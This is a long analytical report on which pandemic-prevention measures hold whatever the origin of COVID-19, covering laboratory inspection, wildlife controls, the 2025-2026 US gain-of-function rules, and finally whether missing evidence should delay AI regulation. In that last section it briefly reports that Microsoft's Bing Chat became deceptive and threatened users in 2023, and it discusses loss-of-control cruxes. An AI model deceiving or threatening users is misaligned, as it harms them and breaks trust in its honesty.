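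None of them gives a cost. Suppose that inspecting 100 of the riskiest laboratories costs $1 million each per year, or $1 billion over a decade. To be worthwhile, the inspections would need to remove only a quarter of 1 percent of the worldwide risk if the origin was natural, and an eighth of 1 percent if it was a leak. The firm sceptic would need them to remove about 6 percent, which is more demanding but not absurd. Reporting would also supply the accident data that Fouchier and his critics lacked. Inspection and no-fault reporting hold under either origin, at least within a country. International inspections would face a political obstacle in both cases. Tabarrok notes that the United States has been the main opponent of using the Biological Weapons Convention for them.

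A weaker version of the higher-containment rule is sensible under either origin, because the danger comes from the virus in the laboratory now. Tabarrok wants scientists to do gain-of-function work on potential pandemic viruses only after a review, and only at BSL-3 or BSL-4. Journals would enforce this by requiring proof of safety practices before publishing. According to City Journal, researchers in Wuhan manipulated SARS-related coronaviruses at BSL-2, which would be a reason for the rule even if none of those viruses ever escaped.

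Tabarrok also calls the cost of upgrading the world's BSL-2 laboratories "comparatively minor" beside the tens of trillions that COVID-19 cost. That is the wrong comparison, since the upgrades would remove only part of a risk that may never materialise. If 10,000 laboratories needed $1 million each, the programme would have to remove 2.5 percent of the research risk to pay for itself if COVID-19 had a natural origin, but only 1.25 percent if it came from a leak. A programme that removed 2 percent would therefore be worth its cost only if there had been a leak. Most ordinary laboratories handle nothing that could cause a pandemic, so governments can avoid making the decision depend on the origin by upgrading only those that do.

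They would also need to know which upgrades work. Koblentz reports that there is almost no research on whether the extra precautions at "BSL-3+" laboratories add enough safety for the riskier work done there. A trial of those precautions would probably improve containment rules more than another report on Wuhan would.

Of the 57 BSL-3+ laboratories that Koblentz's project has found, 80 percent are in urban areas. Tabarrok would keep BSL-4 laboratories out of big cities and hurricane zones. Distance from a city would have helped against the airborne leak in Lanzhou. It would have helped much less in Beijing, where the infected student travelled home, and less still with a virus like SARS-CoV-2, which people can spread before they feel ill. The benefit is therefore modest even if a leak is confirmed. Choosing a remote site for a new laboratory may cost little, although it could make staff harder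 to recruit. Moving an existing laboratory means paying for the building twice, so the measure holds under either origin only for new ones. Remote sites could also make a future dispute easier to settle, because an outbreak next to an isolated laboratory would be harder to dismiss as coincidence than one in a city of 11 million.

### Surveillance and the wildlife trade

The value of disease surveillance arguably depends least on the origin. Koblentz recommends testing wastewater, which can reveal an outbreak whatever its source. Tabarrok adds building libraries of candidate vaccines and keeping production lines ready, so that a new vaccine could be available within 100 days. In the earlier example, the total pandemic rate was 0.34 per decade if the origin was natural and 0.40 if it was a leak. Reducing the losses by 1 percent would be worth $34 billion in the first case and $40 billion in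 the second, a difference of less than a fifth.

Surveillance cannot prevent the first infection, and somebody has to fund it through the many years when it finds nothing. But detecting an outbreak earlier also lets investigators start closer to the first patient, before memories fade and traders sell the animals. Better surveillance now is therefore the most practical way to avoid another unresolved origin.

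Some controls on the wildlife trade also hold under either origin. Vora reports that nearly 3 billion wild animals have legally entered the United States in 20 years, and that importers and exporters can often vouch for the animals' health themselves. In 2003, more than 70 people in the Midwest fell ill with mpox, which had arrived in rodents imported from Ghana as pets. The government banned imports of African rodents and did little else. Vora would allow imports only from a short list of low-risk species.

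In the invented example earlier in this report, wildlife controls lose money if COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The histories of SARS and mpox give reason to doubt that well-chosen controls would lose money in that case. A proven market origin would further strengthen the case for them by showing how much of the natural risk comes through markets.

Enforcement is the larger uncertainty. *The Origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Gronvall, 2023) reports that China had strict laws on animal markets before the pandemic, but local officials ignored violations and an illegal trade worth between $18 billion and more than $75 billion a year continued. People who earn that money will resist losing it. A total ban that officials don't enforce could leave the animals on sale and put them beyond the reach of health inspectors. Screening and limits on the riskiest species are easier to defend than a total ban.

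### Collecting and altering viruses

The origin matters more for the collection of wild viruses, because this work could provide warning or cause infection. Koblentz notes that only about 30 of the 200 bat coronaviruses known by 2019 had been fully sequenced. If SARS-CoV-2 came through the wildlife trade, that gap looks like a reason to collect more. If a researcher caught it in a cave, or a stored sample escaped, collecting more could cause the next pandemic.

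Unlike a halt to collecting, safety standards for fieldwork hold under either origin. Few countries have them, and the United States does not. Protective equipment and training would make sampling slower and more expensive, but they would be worth having even if the origin was natural, since a virus that can jump to a market trader can also jump to a scientist. They would also address the possibility that a researcher was infected in the field, which laboratory rules do not cover.

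Even proof of a laboratory origin might not justify a broad ban on gain-of-function research, because the escaped virus may have been a natural one. The New Republic's *The Latest Lab Leak Controversy Doesn't Mean What Conservatives Think It Does* makes this argument about two agencies that favoured a leak but also pointed to a natural virus.

Views on a ban also depend on the benefits of gain-of-function research, and evidence about those benefits could change more votes than evidence about Wuhan. City Journal reports that some critics see no benefits from the research so far. Anyone who agrees should support a ban under either origin, since it would remove some risk without losing any benefit. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, told the Senate that defining the research too broadly would "really cripple the biomedical research enterprise". Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle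 to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) explains that virologists use the term "gain-of-function" for a wide range of experiments, many of them low-risk. Someone who shares Garry's view might oppose a broad ban even after a proven leak.

The narrower version is independent review, before funding, of experiments that could make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic. This causes some delay but leaves harmless work alone. It holds under either origin, provided that the definition of these experiments is narrow. Gronvall warns that researchers elsewhere will continue such work whatever the United States does, and that US scientists who have to stop will lose their influence over how safely others work. That is a good argument against a unilateral ban, but a weaker one against a review that most projects would pass quickly.

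### Compensation and blame

Demands that China pay for the pandemic depend on its origin more than anything else on the list. They would require proof that the virus came from a laboratory, which laboratory was responsible, and what it did wrong. Moodie and Evans point out that international law has no precedent for holding a country liable for a pandemic, and that the United States, with its own record of accidents, might one day regret creating one.

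Blame seems to have already made China less cooperative. The epidemiologist Ray Yip thought China's attitude shifted when it began to feel humiliated, according to Prospect's *Three years on, Covid lab leak theories aren't going away*. But China had its own reasons for secrecy, so a kinder tone might not have persuaded it to share its records.

A natural origin would not clear China's government, though City Journal suggests it would. If officials tolerated an illegal trade that started the pandemic, they share responsibility for it. Withholding patient data from other countries was also wrong, wherever the virus came from. Penalties for concealing an outbreak can therefore be justified under either origin, while the case for compensation for causing one depends on which origin is correct.

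The table compares the measures. "Natural" and "laboratory" refer to the origin of COVID-19.

| Measure | How the answer changes the benefit | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and no-fault accident reporting | About twice as large if laboratory | Inspectors and staff time | Passes |
| Higher containment | About twice as large if laboratory | Construction, slower research | Weaker form: only for potential pandemic viruses |
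| Siting away from cities | Larger if laboratory, but modest either way | Low for new buildings, high for moves | Weaker form: only new laboratories |
| Disease surveillance | Slightly larger if laboratory | Years of testing that find nothing | Passes |
| Wildlife-trade controls | Somewhat larger if natural | Lost income, enforcement | Passes for high-risk species; a total ban is doubtful |
| Halt to collecting wild viruses | Could change from harmful to useful | Lost warning of new viruses | Fails; field-safety standards pass |
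| Broad gain-of-function ban | Larger if scientists had altered the virus | Lost research, of disputed value | Fails; narrow independent review passes |
| Compensation from China | Depends on proof of fault | Less cooperation, a risky precedent | Fails; penalties for concealment pass |

### When money is short

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told Goldman in a *5 Questions* interview that it is worth knowing which origin is more likely, because measures against spillover would look very different from measures against laboratory accidents and both would be "resource intensive".

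He is right if the two compete for the same money, but the answer would often leave the ranking unchanged. On the figures above, a laboratory measure is worth twice as much if the origin was a leak as it is if the origin was natural, while a wildlife measure is worth about a tenth less. The laboratory measure's value relative to the wildlife measure therefore rises by a factor of about 2.2. That reverses the ranking only if the wildlife measure was ahead under a natural origin by less than 2.2 to one. If wildlife controls prevented five times as much loss per dollar under a natural origin, they would still be the better buy under a leak. For someone who thought leaks very rare but had little confidence in that view, the factor is nearly seven, so the answer would change the ranking more often.

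Many of the measures that pass also use different resources from one another. For example, a journal's publication rule takes no money from market inspections. Legislators' time may be scarcer than money. That is a reason to put both kinds of measure in one bill, as Romney's remark implies, provided each would be worth passing alone.

### Whether accountability needs a culprit

Koblentz doesn't want reform to wait until the origin is known, but also gives the best reasons for continuing to investigate it. Identifying who carried out a biological attack is the first step towards holding them accountable, and a government that expects to escape blame may attack again. After an accident, the laboratory responsible and others that use the same procedures need to know what went wrong.

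Moodie and Evans make one exception to their argument. If the virus had come from a weapons programme, other countries would need to know so that they could respond to the treaty violation. But Koblentz testified that US intelligence agencies had unanimously rejected the idea that anyone developed the virus as a weapon, so the exception matters little here.

In TIME's *Knowing the Origins of COVID-19 Won't Change Much* (2022), Robert Gallo and Dean Jamison argue that knowing a disease's origin rarely affects policy. They say that it took about 14 years to trace HIV to chimpanzees and about a decade to pin down the origin of SARS, and that governments changed little in response. This may show only that governments failed to use what they learned. Koblentz gives counterexamples. In 1854 John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump, and removing its handle stopped the outbreak.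 After investigators identified a US Army researcher as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, new rules put more emphasis on insider threats.

There is still a case for a proper inquiry into the pandemic's origin while the reforms go ahead. In *Open the Files*, Harrison and Sachs (2026) call for an independent inquiry with subpoena power, after Anthony Fauci declined more than 100 times to answer questions at a Senate hearing in July. Such an inquiry could establish what US agencies funded and knew even if China's records stayed closed. Gostin and Gronvall also see "intrinsic value" in knowing the cause after so much loss, a value that is left out of any calculation based only on future decisions.

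Accountability can also conflict with prevention. Tabarrok warns that blame leads people to hide evidence, and prefers something like hospital conferences where doctors discuss their mistakes openly to redesign procedures. A no-fault system gives up some deterrence in exchange for more reports. Governments could keep much of both by protecting people who report an accident promptly and punishing those who conceal one.

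### Reform that rests on a disputed claim

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-time critic of gain-of-function research, doubts that staying neutral about the origin will get any regulation passed. When Romney asked why the origin question attracted so much energy, Ebright replied that scientists had resisted regulation for two decades. He thought there would be political will to impose it only after people acknowledged "a very real possibility" of a laboratory origin.

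Public belief in a leak has not been enough to focus attention on laboratory safety. Wallace-Wells cites a 2023 poll in which two-thirds of Americans thought the pandemic began in a laboratory, up from just over half in 2021, yet laboratory safety received less attention than old arguments about masks and school closures. Ebright could answer that he meant acknowledgment by scientists and officials, but he is asking them to accept that a leak is possible, which they can do without deciding that one happened.

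Presenting a leak in Wuhan as fact, as the White House does, is a riskier way to justify biosafety law than citing undisputed accidents, such as the 2004 SARS escape in Beijing. If a law's stated purpose is to prevent a repeat of the Wuhan leak, opponents can attack it by disputing that leak, and new evidence for a market origin would give them a reason to repeal it. *COVID conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), written by virologists and published by the University of Sydney, already describes unsupported claims about the origin as an obstacle to prevention.

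## United States pathogen-research rules made during the dispute

Since 2024, the US government has rewritten its rules for risky pathogen research three times without waiting to learn whether COVID-19 came from a Wuhan laboratory. The latest version bans federal funding for some experiments. This record helps test Richard Ebright's view that officials will regulate only once they take a laboratory origin seriously.

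### The rules before 2025

The first strict rule came in October 2014, before the pandemic. After a run of accidents in federal laboratories involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, the White House stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Gounder (2026) recounts in *Fauci hearing fact-check* that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, sent 18 letters to 14 universities telling them to stop the work. Congressional researchers later could not determine which of the 36 projects first identified had paused.

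A 2017 framework let the work resume and required special review only for projects that would enhance a pathogen likely both to spread easily among people and to make them seriously ill. A virus taken from nature never counted as enhanced, however dangerous it was. According to the government auditors whom Gounder cites, the health department changed three projects and did not fund a fourth. Britschgi (2025) therefore seems to be wrong to write, in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, that the reviewers let almost every project proceed unmodified. A more serious criticism of the framework is that only those four projects reached the reviewers in more than seven years.

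The government's biosecurity advisory board began discussing reforms in January 2020, before the argument about Wuhan was fully under way, but set them aside to work on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). In 2023 the board recommended that the rules cover pathogens that were moderately transmissible or moderately virulent, without requiring both. The Biden administration adopted this recommendation in May 2024, to take effect a year later. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had estimated the risk of influenza research in 2014, gave the new policy an A minus but regretted that the public would learn so little about the projects under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

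On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Research institutions had already prepared to follow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### Executive Order 14292 and the 40 suspended projects

Trump's order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to write permanent rules. It also ended funding for such work in countries like China and Iran, and in others with too little oversight, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025).

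In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, and even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list. It included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, but hardly any on viruses. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in the journal Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied antibodies without using pathogens directly.

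Ebright told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for virology had "nullified" the order by not reporting their riskiest projects. This is an allegation, but a vague definition that each office interpreted differently could also have produced a similar list. Either way, the suspensions stopped some fairly safe work and probably missed some of the work that most worried the order's supporters.

OSTP's permanent rules were due on 2 September 2025 and came more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the drafts until the agency let him go, said the arguments he saw were mostly about how much the public would be told and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds. Neither issue depends on where COVID-19 came from.

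### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes of concern. In plainer words than the original, they are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
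3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing the species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The ban covers research only if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these consequences as substantial harm to areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is an outbreak that sends so many people to hospital that the health system cannot work properly. The policy sets no threshold for the number of deaths or the probability of an accident.

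A team that lets tuberculosis bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic produces the third outcome, but the ban covers the experiment only if reviewers think the resistant strain could do damage on that scale. A team that makes bird flu spread through the air between ferrets produces the fourth outcome and would probably meet the second condition too. Whether the ban covers much of the suspended tuberculosis work may therefore depend on how reviewers interpret one phrase in the second condition.

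Earlier federal rules relied largely on lists of pathogens, while the new rule covers any biological agent. This is an advantage because an undiscovered virus cannot be listed, but it means researchers have to judge the consequences themselves.

The government may also fund an intermediate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, after an outside review. This category covers work that experts would expect to produce one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". The line between a non-trivial likelihood and a substantial risk is unclear, so an experiment with a 5 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible might be fundable or forbidden. The definitions add to the uncertainty by requiring a risk-mitigation plan for research in this category and then stating that such a plan is not a way of allowing the research to proceed.

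### Attestations, review and penalties

The checks begin with the scientist who leads the project:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal might fall under the definitions and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
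4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Emergencies and national security projects can get a 30-day review.
5. If the agency funds the project, the committee checks it at least once a year.

A scientist whose work unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, says the review body will stop funding agencies from assessing their own projects. It goes further than the 2024 policy, which left agencies to decide which experiments needed tougher scrutiny. It must also name its members and publish an annual report, which partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy. But the funding agencies set the body up, and government officials will sit on it, so it is likely to be independent of any one funder but not of the government. Britschgi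 notes that fully separate oversight would need an act of Congress.

The review body may also audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that the rules do not apply, each year. There is no minimum, so a year with no audits would comply. Even at the maximum, the random audit would miss three out of four false declarations that year, though funding agencies are also supposed to check attestations.

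Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The penalties can also apply to scientists who fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous.

### Foreign, private and computational research

The policy bars federal money for life-science research in a "country of concern", and for research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. The ban covers harmless work as well as dangerous work. Before funding other risky research abroad, agencies must judge whether oversight there is good enough.

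The value of the ban, like that of any halt to collecting wild viruses, depends heavily on the origin of COVID-19. American agencies had paid for bat-virus research in China because the bats carrying the closest relatives of the 2002 SARS virus live there.

Scientists also disagree about whether such research gives useful warning of new diseases. Gounder describes a 2018 Nature article by Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, who later co-wrote a well-known paper arguing that SARS-CoV-2 was not manipulated in a laboratory. The three expected surveys of wildlife viruses to turn up thousands of candidates, each unlikely to cause an outbreak, and preferred to monitor people. But the ban seems to cover federally funded monitoring of people in China too.

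Within the United States, the policy's main gap is privately funded research. An institution that takes federal money must report any privately funded gain-of-function work to its main funding agency every year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could count against it if it later applies for federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. Without it, a ban on federal funding could move some experiments to places with less scrutiny.

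Purely computational research is also exempt, even when it produces a design for a new pathogen, unless it involves an entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will instead convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. The exemption is sensible for laboratory accidents, because computational work involves no physical pathogen that could infect anyone. But the rules give much less protection against somebody who steals the design and makes the pathogen elsewhere.

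### Where implementation stands

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, but the government released it on 28 July, and its parts have different deadlines. These differences explain most of the conflicting dates in news reports.

| Task | Time allowed | Deadline from 20 July | Deadline from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
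| Departments finish their own guidance; institutions form committees | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, gives mid-November as the implementation date, which fits the 120-day limit. Huxiu, counting from the release, gives 26 October as the date for the review body.

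The first two deadlines had passed by early December 2026 on either count, but it is unclear whether agencies met them. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the end of the suspensions depend on both the guidance and the review body. In September, more than a year after the first suspensions, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused.

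### The government's reasons and the objections

The government mainly argues that the risks of some experiments outweigh their benefits and that nobody should do them anywhere. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in a statement from his department, HHS, that the government should protect Americans and "not fund research that could put them at risk". Bhattacharya added that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research is hugely beneficial. The policy allows the development of vaccines and other medical defences to continue.

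ASM, the microbiologists' professional body formerly known as the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight but expects the broad definitions to stop research that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. ASM's members have an interest in the outcome because they depend on research grants. But the society can point to the tuberculosis projects, which a broad definition has already stopped even though they posed little pandemic risk.

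Lipsitch's criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest because he has campaigned for tighter control for years. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him telling Science that implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports him, because a lenient review body could decide that almost nothing threatens society on the required scale, while a strict one could decide that almost any altered pathogen might. Worked examples in the guidance, such as a resistant tuberculosis strain and a ferret-adapted influenza virus, would remove much of the uncertainty.

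Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins immunologist who wants oversight whatever the virus's origin, went further, telling Science that the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious disease. The exemption for medical defences is some evidence against that motive, but a policy can discourage useful research without anybody intending it. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists often do experiments because they cannot predict the results.

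An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty could discourage research. A laboratory that receives $1 million a year in federal funding would lose $5 million from a full five-year bar. If its head estimates a 2 percent chance that an experiment will accidentally break the rules, the expected penalty is $100,000. The laboratory would drop any experiment worth less than that to the laboratory, even if it were worth millions to patients. Clearer rules would lower the chance of an accidental violation without weakening the penalty for deliberate ones.

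### Two measures less tied to the origin

NIH proposed a separate biosafety policy in August 2026 that has attracted less attention. Its current guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old, cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the replacement would cover all laboratory research with biohazards, including unaltered microbes that cause disease in people. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds it.

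This would fill a gap in the July policy, which does little about natural viruses that scientists store and study without modifying them. The SARS virus that escaped in Beijing in 2004 was such a virus, and one of the three laboratory explanations for COVID-19 also involves one. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two sets of rules, institutions would have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, confirmed or possible laboratory infections, and any release that could endanger the community. NIH already requires immediate notice of possible exposures at those levels, so the main gain would be covering a wider range of research.

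The draft applies only to work "in laboratory settings", so it would not cover a scientist who catches a virus while sampling bats in a cave. NIH took comments until 19 October and plans to wait six months after publishing the final version before applying it, so the policy would take effect in April 2027 at the earliest.

The other measure is screening the orders that companies receive for synthetic DNA, to check whether a requested sequence could help somebody build a dangerous pathogen. That risk would exist even if no laboratory had ever had an accident. Screening also matters for the computational exemption, because anybody who wants to turn a digital design into a virus needs the DNA.

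Screening rules are less advanced than those for gain-of-function research. OSTP missed an August 2025 deadline for a new or revised screening policy. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and security experts in asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping, because AI could help more people acquire biological weapons. Executives of two DNA companies that the law would regulate also signed the request. Gounder identifies the Senate bill as the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in February.

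### How much the laboratory hypothesis mattered

Officials relied on the laboratory hypothesis more when they announced the 2025 order than when they published the 2026 policy. At the signing, Trump suggested that the pandemic might not have happened without gain-of-function research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Targeting Gain-of-Function Virus Research* (2025). Bhattacharya said many scientists believed such research was responsible for the pandemic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump freezes funding for virus research blamed for starting COVID-19 pandemic*. Kennedy gave a reason that does not depend on what happened in Wuhan, writing in a post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump orders curb on virus research* that no laboratory is "immune from leaks".

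Neither the July 2026 policy nor the two statements the health department released with it mention COVID-19, so proof of a market origin would not undermine the policy's stated reasons. It might still weaken political support for the policy, because the same administration has kept arguing for a lab leak. In March 2026, Bhattacharya opened a new NIH lecture series with a talk arguing for a leak, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture* (2026).

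The record only partly supports Ebright's view. The administration most convinced of a leak introduced the first explicit ban, but the Obama administration stopped funding a whole class of experiments in 2014, years before COVID-19, because of ordinary accidents. The Biden administration's 2024 rules fall between these two cases. The pandemic and concern about US-funded research in Wuhan prompted them, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but the government had not concluded that a leak had happened.

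### Party conflict and the wildlife trade

Presidents of both parties have tightened these rules, so party conflict has not prevented reform, but it has made reform less stable and more focused on blame. In Trump's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the administration accuses its predecessor of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. Yet the framework in force throughout Biden's term dated from Trump's first term, and Biden's officials had written a stricter one that Trump replaced before it took effect. Institutions had to prepare for one set of rules, wait more than a year without a permanent replacement, and then prepare for another.

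A bill in Congress has also become tied to the origin dispute. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), sponsored by the Republican Rand Paul, would give an independent board the power to review high-risk research before the government funds it. A committee sent it to the full Senate in September 2025, but the government's July 2026 policy still described private research as a gap that only new legislation could close. Independent review is worth having under either origin, as the previous section argued, but Paul is among the most prominent advocates of the leak theory. His *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul* (2026), given the day after the policy's release, accused Anthony Fauci of promoting a natural origin in public while privately knowing of "a mountain of evidence" for a laboratory origin. Senators who reject that accusation may be reluctant to support his bill, even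 if they agree with its contents. The DNA-screening bill, which has no connection to Wuhan, has sponsors from both parties, but two bills are too few to show that the lack of a connection explains the bipartisan support.

Neither the July policy nor the NIH draft contains controls on the wildlife trade, which is unsurprising because the agencies behind them do not regulate animal imports. But Neil Vora was still asking for basic import limits in 2026, and spillover would probably remain the larger pandemic threat even if a leak were confirmed.

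## Whether missing evidence is a reason to delay AI rules

People who argue about AI rules often disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Most of the missing evidence concerns three cruxes:

- how soon AI systems will far exceed people at most kinds of thinking
- whether such systems will pursue goals that nobody intended
- whether safeguards will improve quickly enough to keep up

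The two sides of the eight-week adversarial collaboration disagreed about versions of all three questions. People would lose control of AI only if all three answers were bad, so a good answer to any one would greatly weaken the case for strict rules. If one answer turned out to be bad, the other two questions would still need to be resolved.

### The case for a high bar

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold the developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have required them to have a way to shut down the models they controlled.

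Five days before Newsom's decision, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence for the risks if they adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

They asked researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a novice can easily find instructions for growing a virus online, a chatbot that repeats them adds little danger. They also wanted a blueprint that matches possible developments with responses, so that people who disagree about how likely AI-assisted cyberattacks are could still agree in advance on what to do if the attacks begin.

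When Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047, he agreed in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but insisted that its approach rest on "empirical evidence and science". Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, complained in a statement on the California State Senate website that Newsom had called the risks urgent while urging caution. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis.

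Newsom's two demands are compatible only if good evidence of a catastrophe can exist before it happens. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that the experts he turned to for help, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had signed the researchers' statement, were to develop a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models. The following year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms, and by that standard a state can have evidence about a disaster that has never occurred.

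Much of the veto message concerns the bill's design. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and Newsom thought smaller ones might be just as dangerous. More evidence of catastrophic risk would not have resolved that objection.

### Whether extinction forecasts can justify a rule

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the narrower argument that forecasters have no good way to justify a probability of extinction from AI. Tokson used maximin to answer this argument. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

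Where evidence is missing, people have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 percent.

A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore put one-in-a-million dangers at 1 percent, ten thousand times too high, and still have an excellent record.

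Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development, but they support policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible", which is close to the strict no-regret test. Even these critics of extinction forecasts accept that governments can act without an agreed probability of extinction.

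Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the forecasts seems mostly right, but it shows that the risk is hard to estimate, not that it is low. One reader asked how the two could then be confident that restricting development would probably increase the risk. The reader also suggested that policies should have to help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

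The small number of deaths from AI so far is not much help in estimating the risk of extinction either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would apply to current technology, not the future systems that worry people.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, argues in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that publishing probabilities lets people see who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores and economic effects, which come often enough for people to check the forecasts. Publishing probabilities helps with the first crux more than with the other two.

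### Who produces the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar for evidence would lead governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. The bias arises partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes became deceptive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them.

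Some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler biases in how it describes them often remain. Researchers' interests also affect what evidence is available. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they emphasised technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Many academics in the field have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

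Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests promoted biased science and then argued it was too early to act. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it can't show that a particular request is a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had company ties that it did not list. Their complaint about disclosure is fair, but the other 12 researchers made the same argument.

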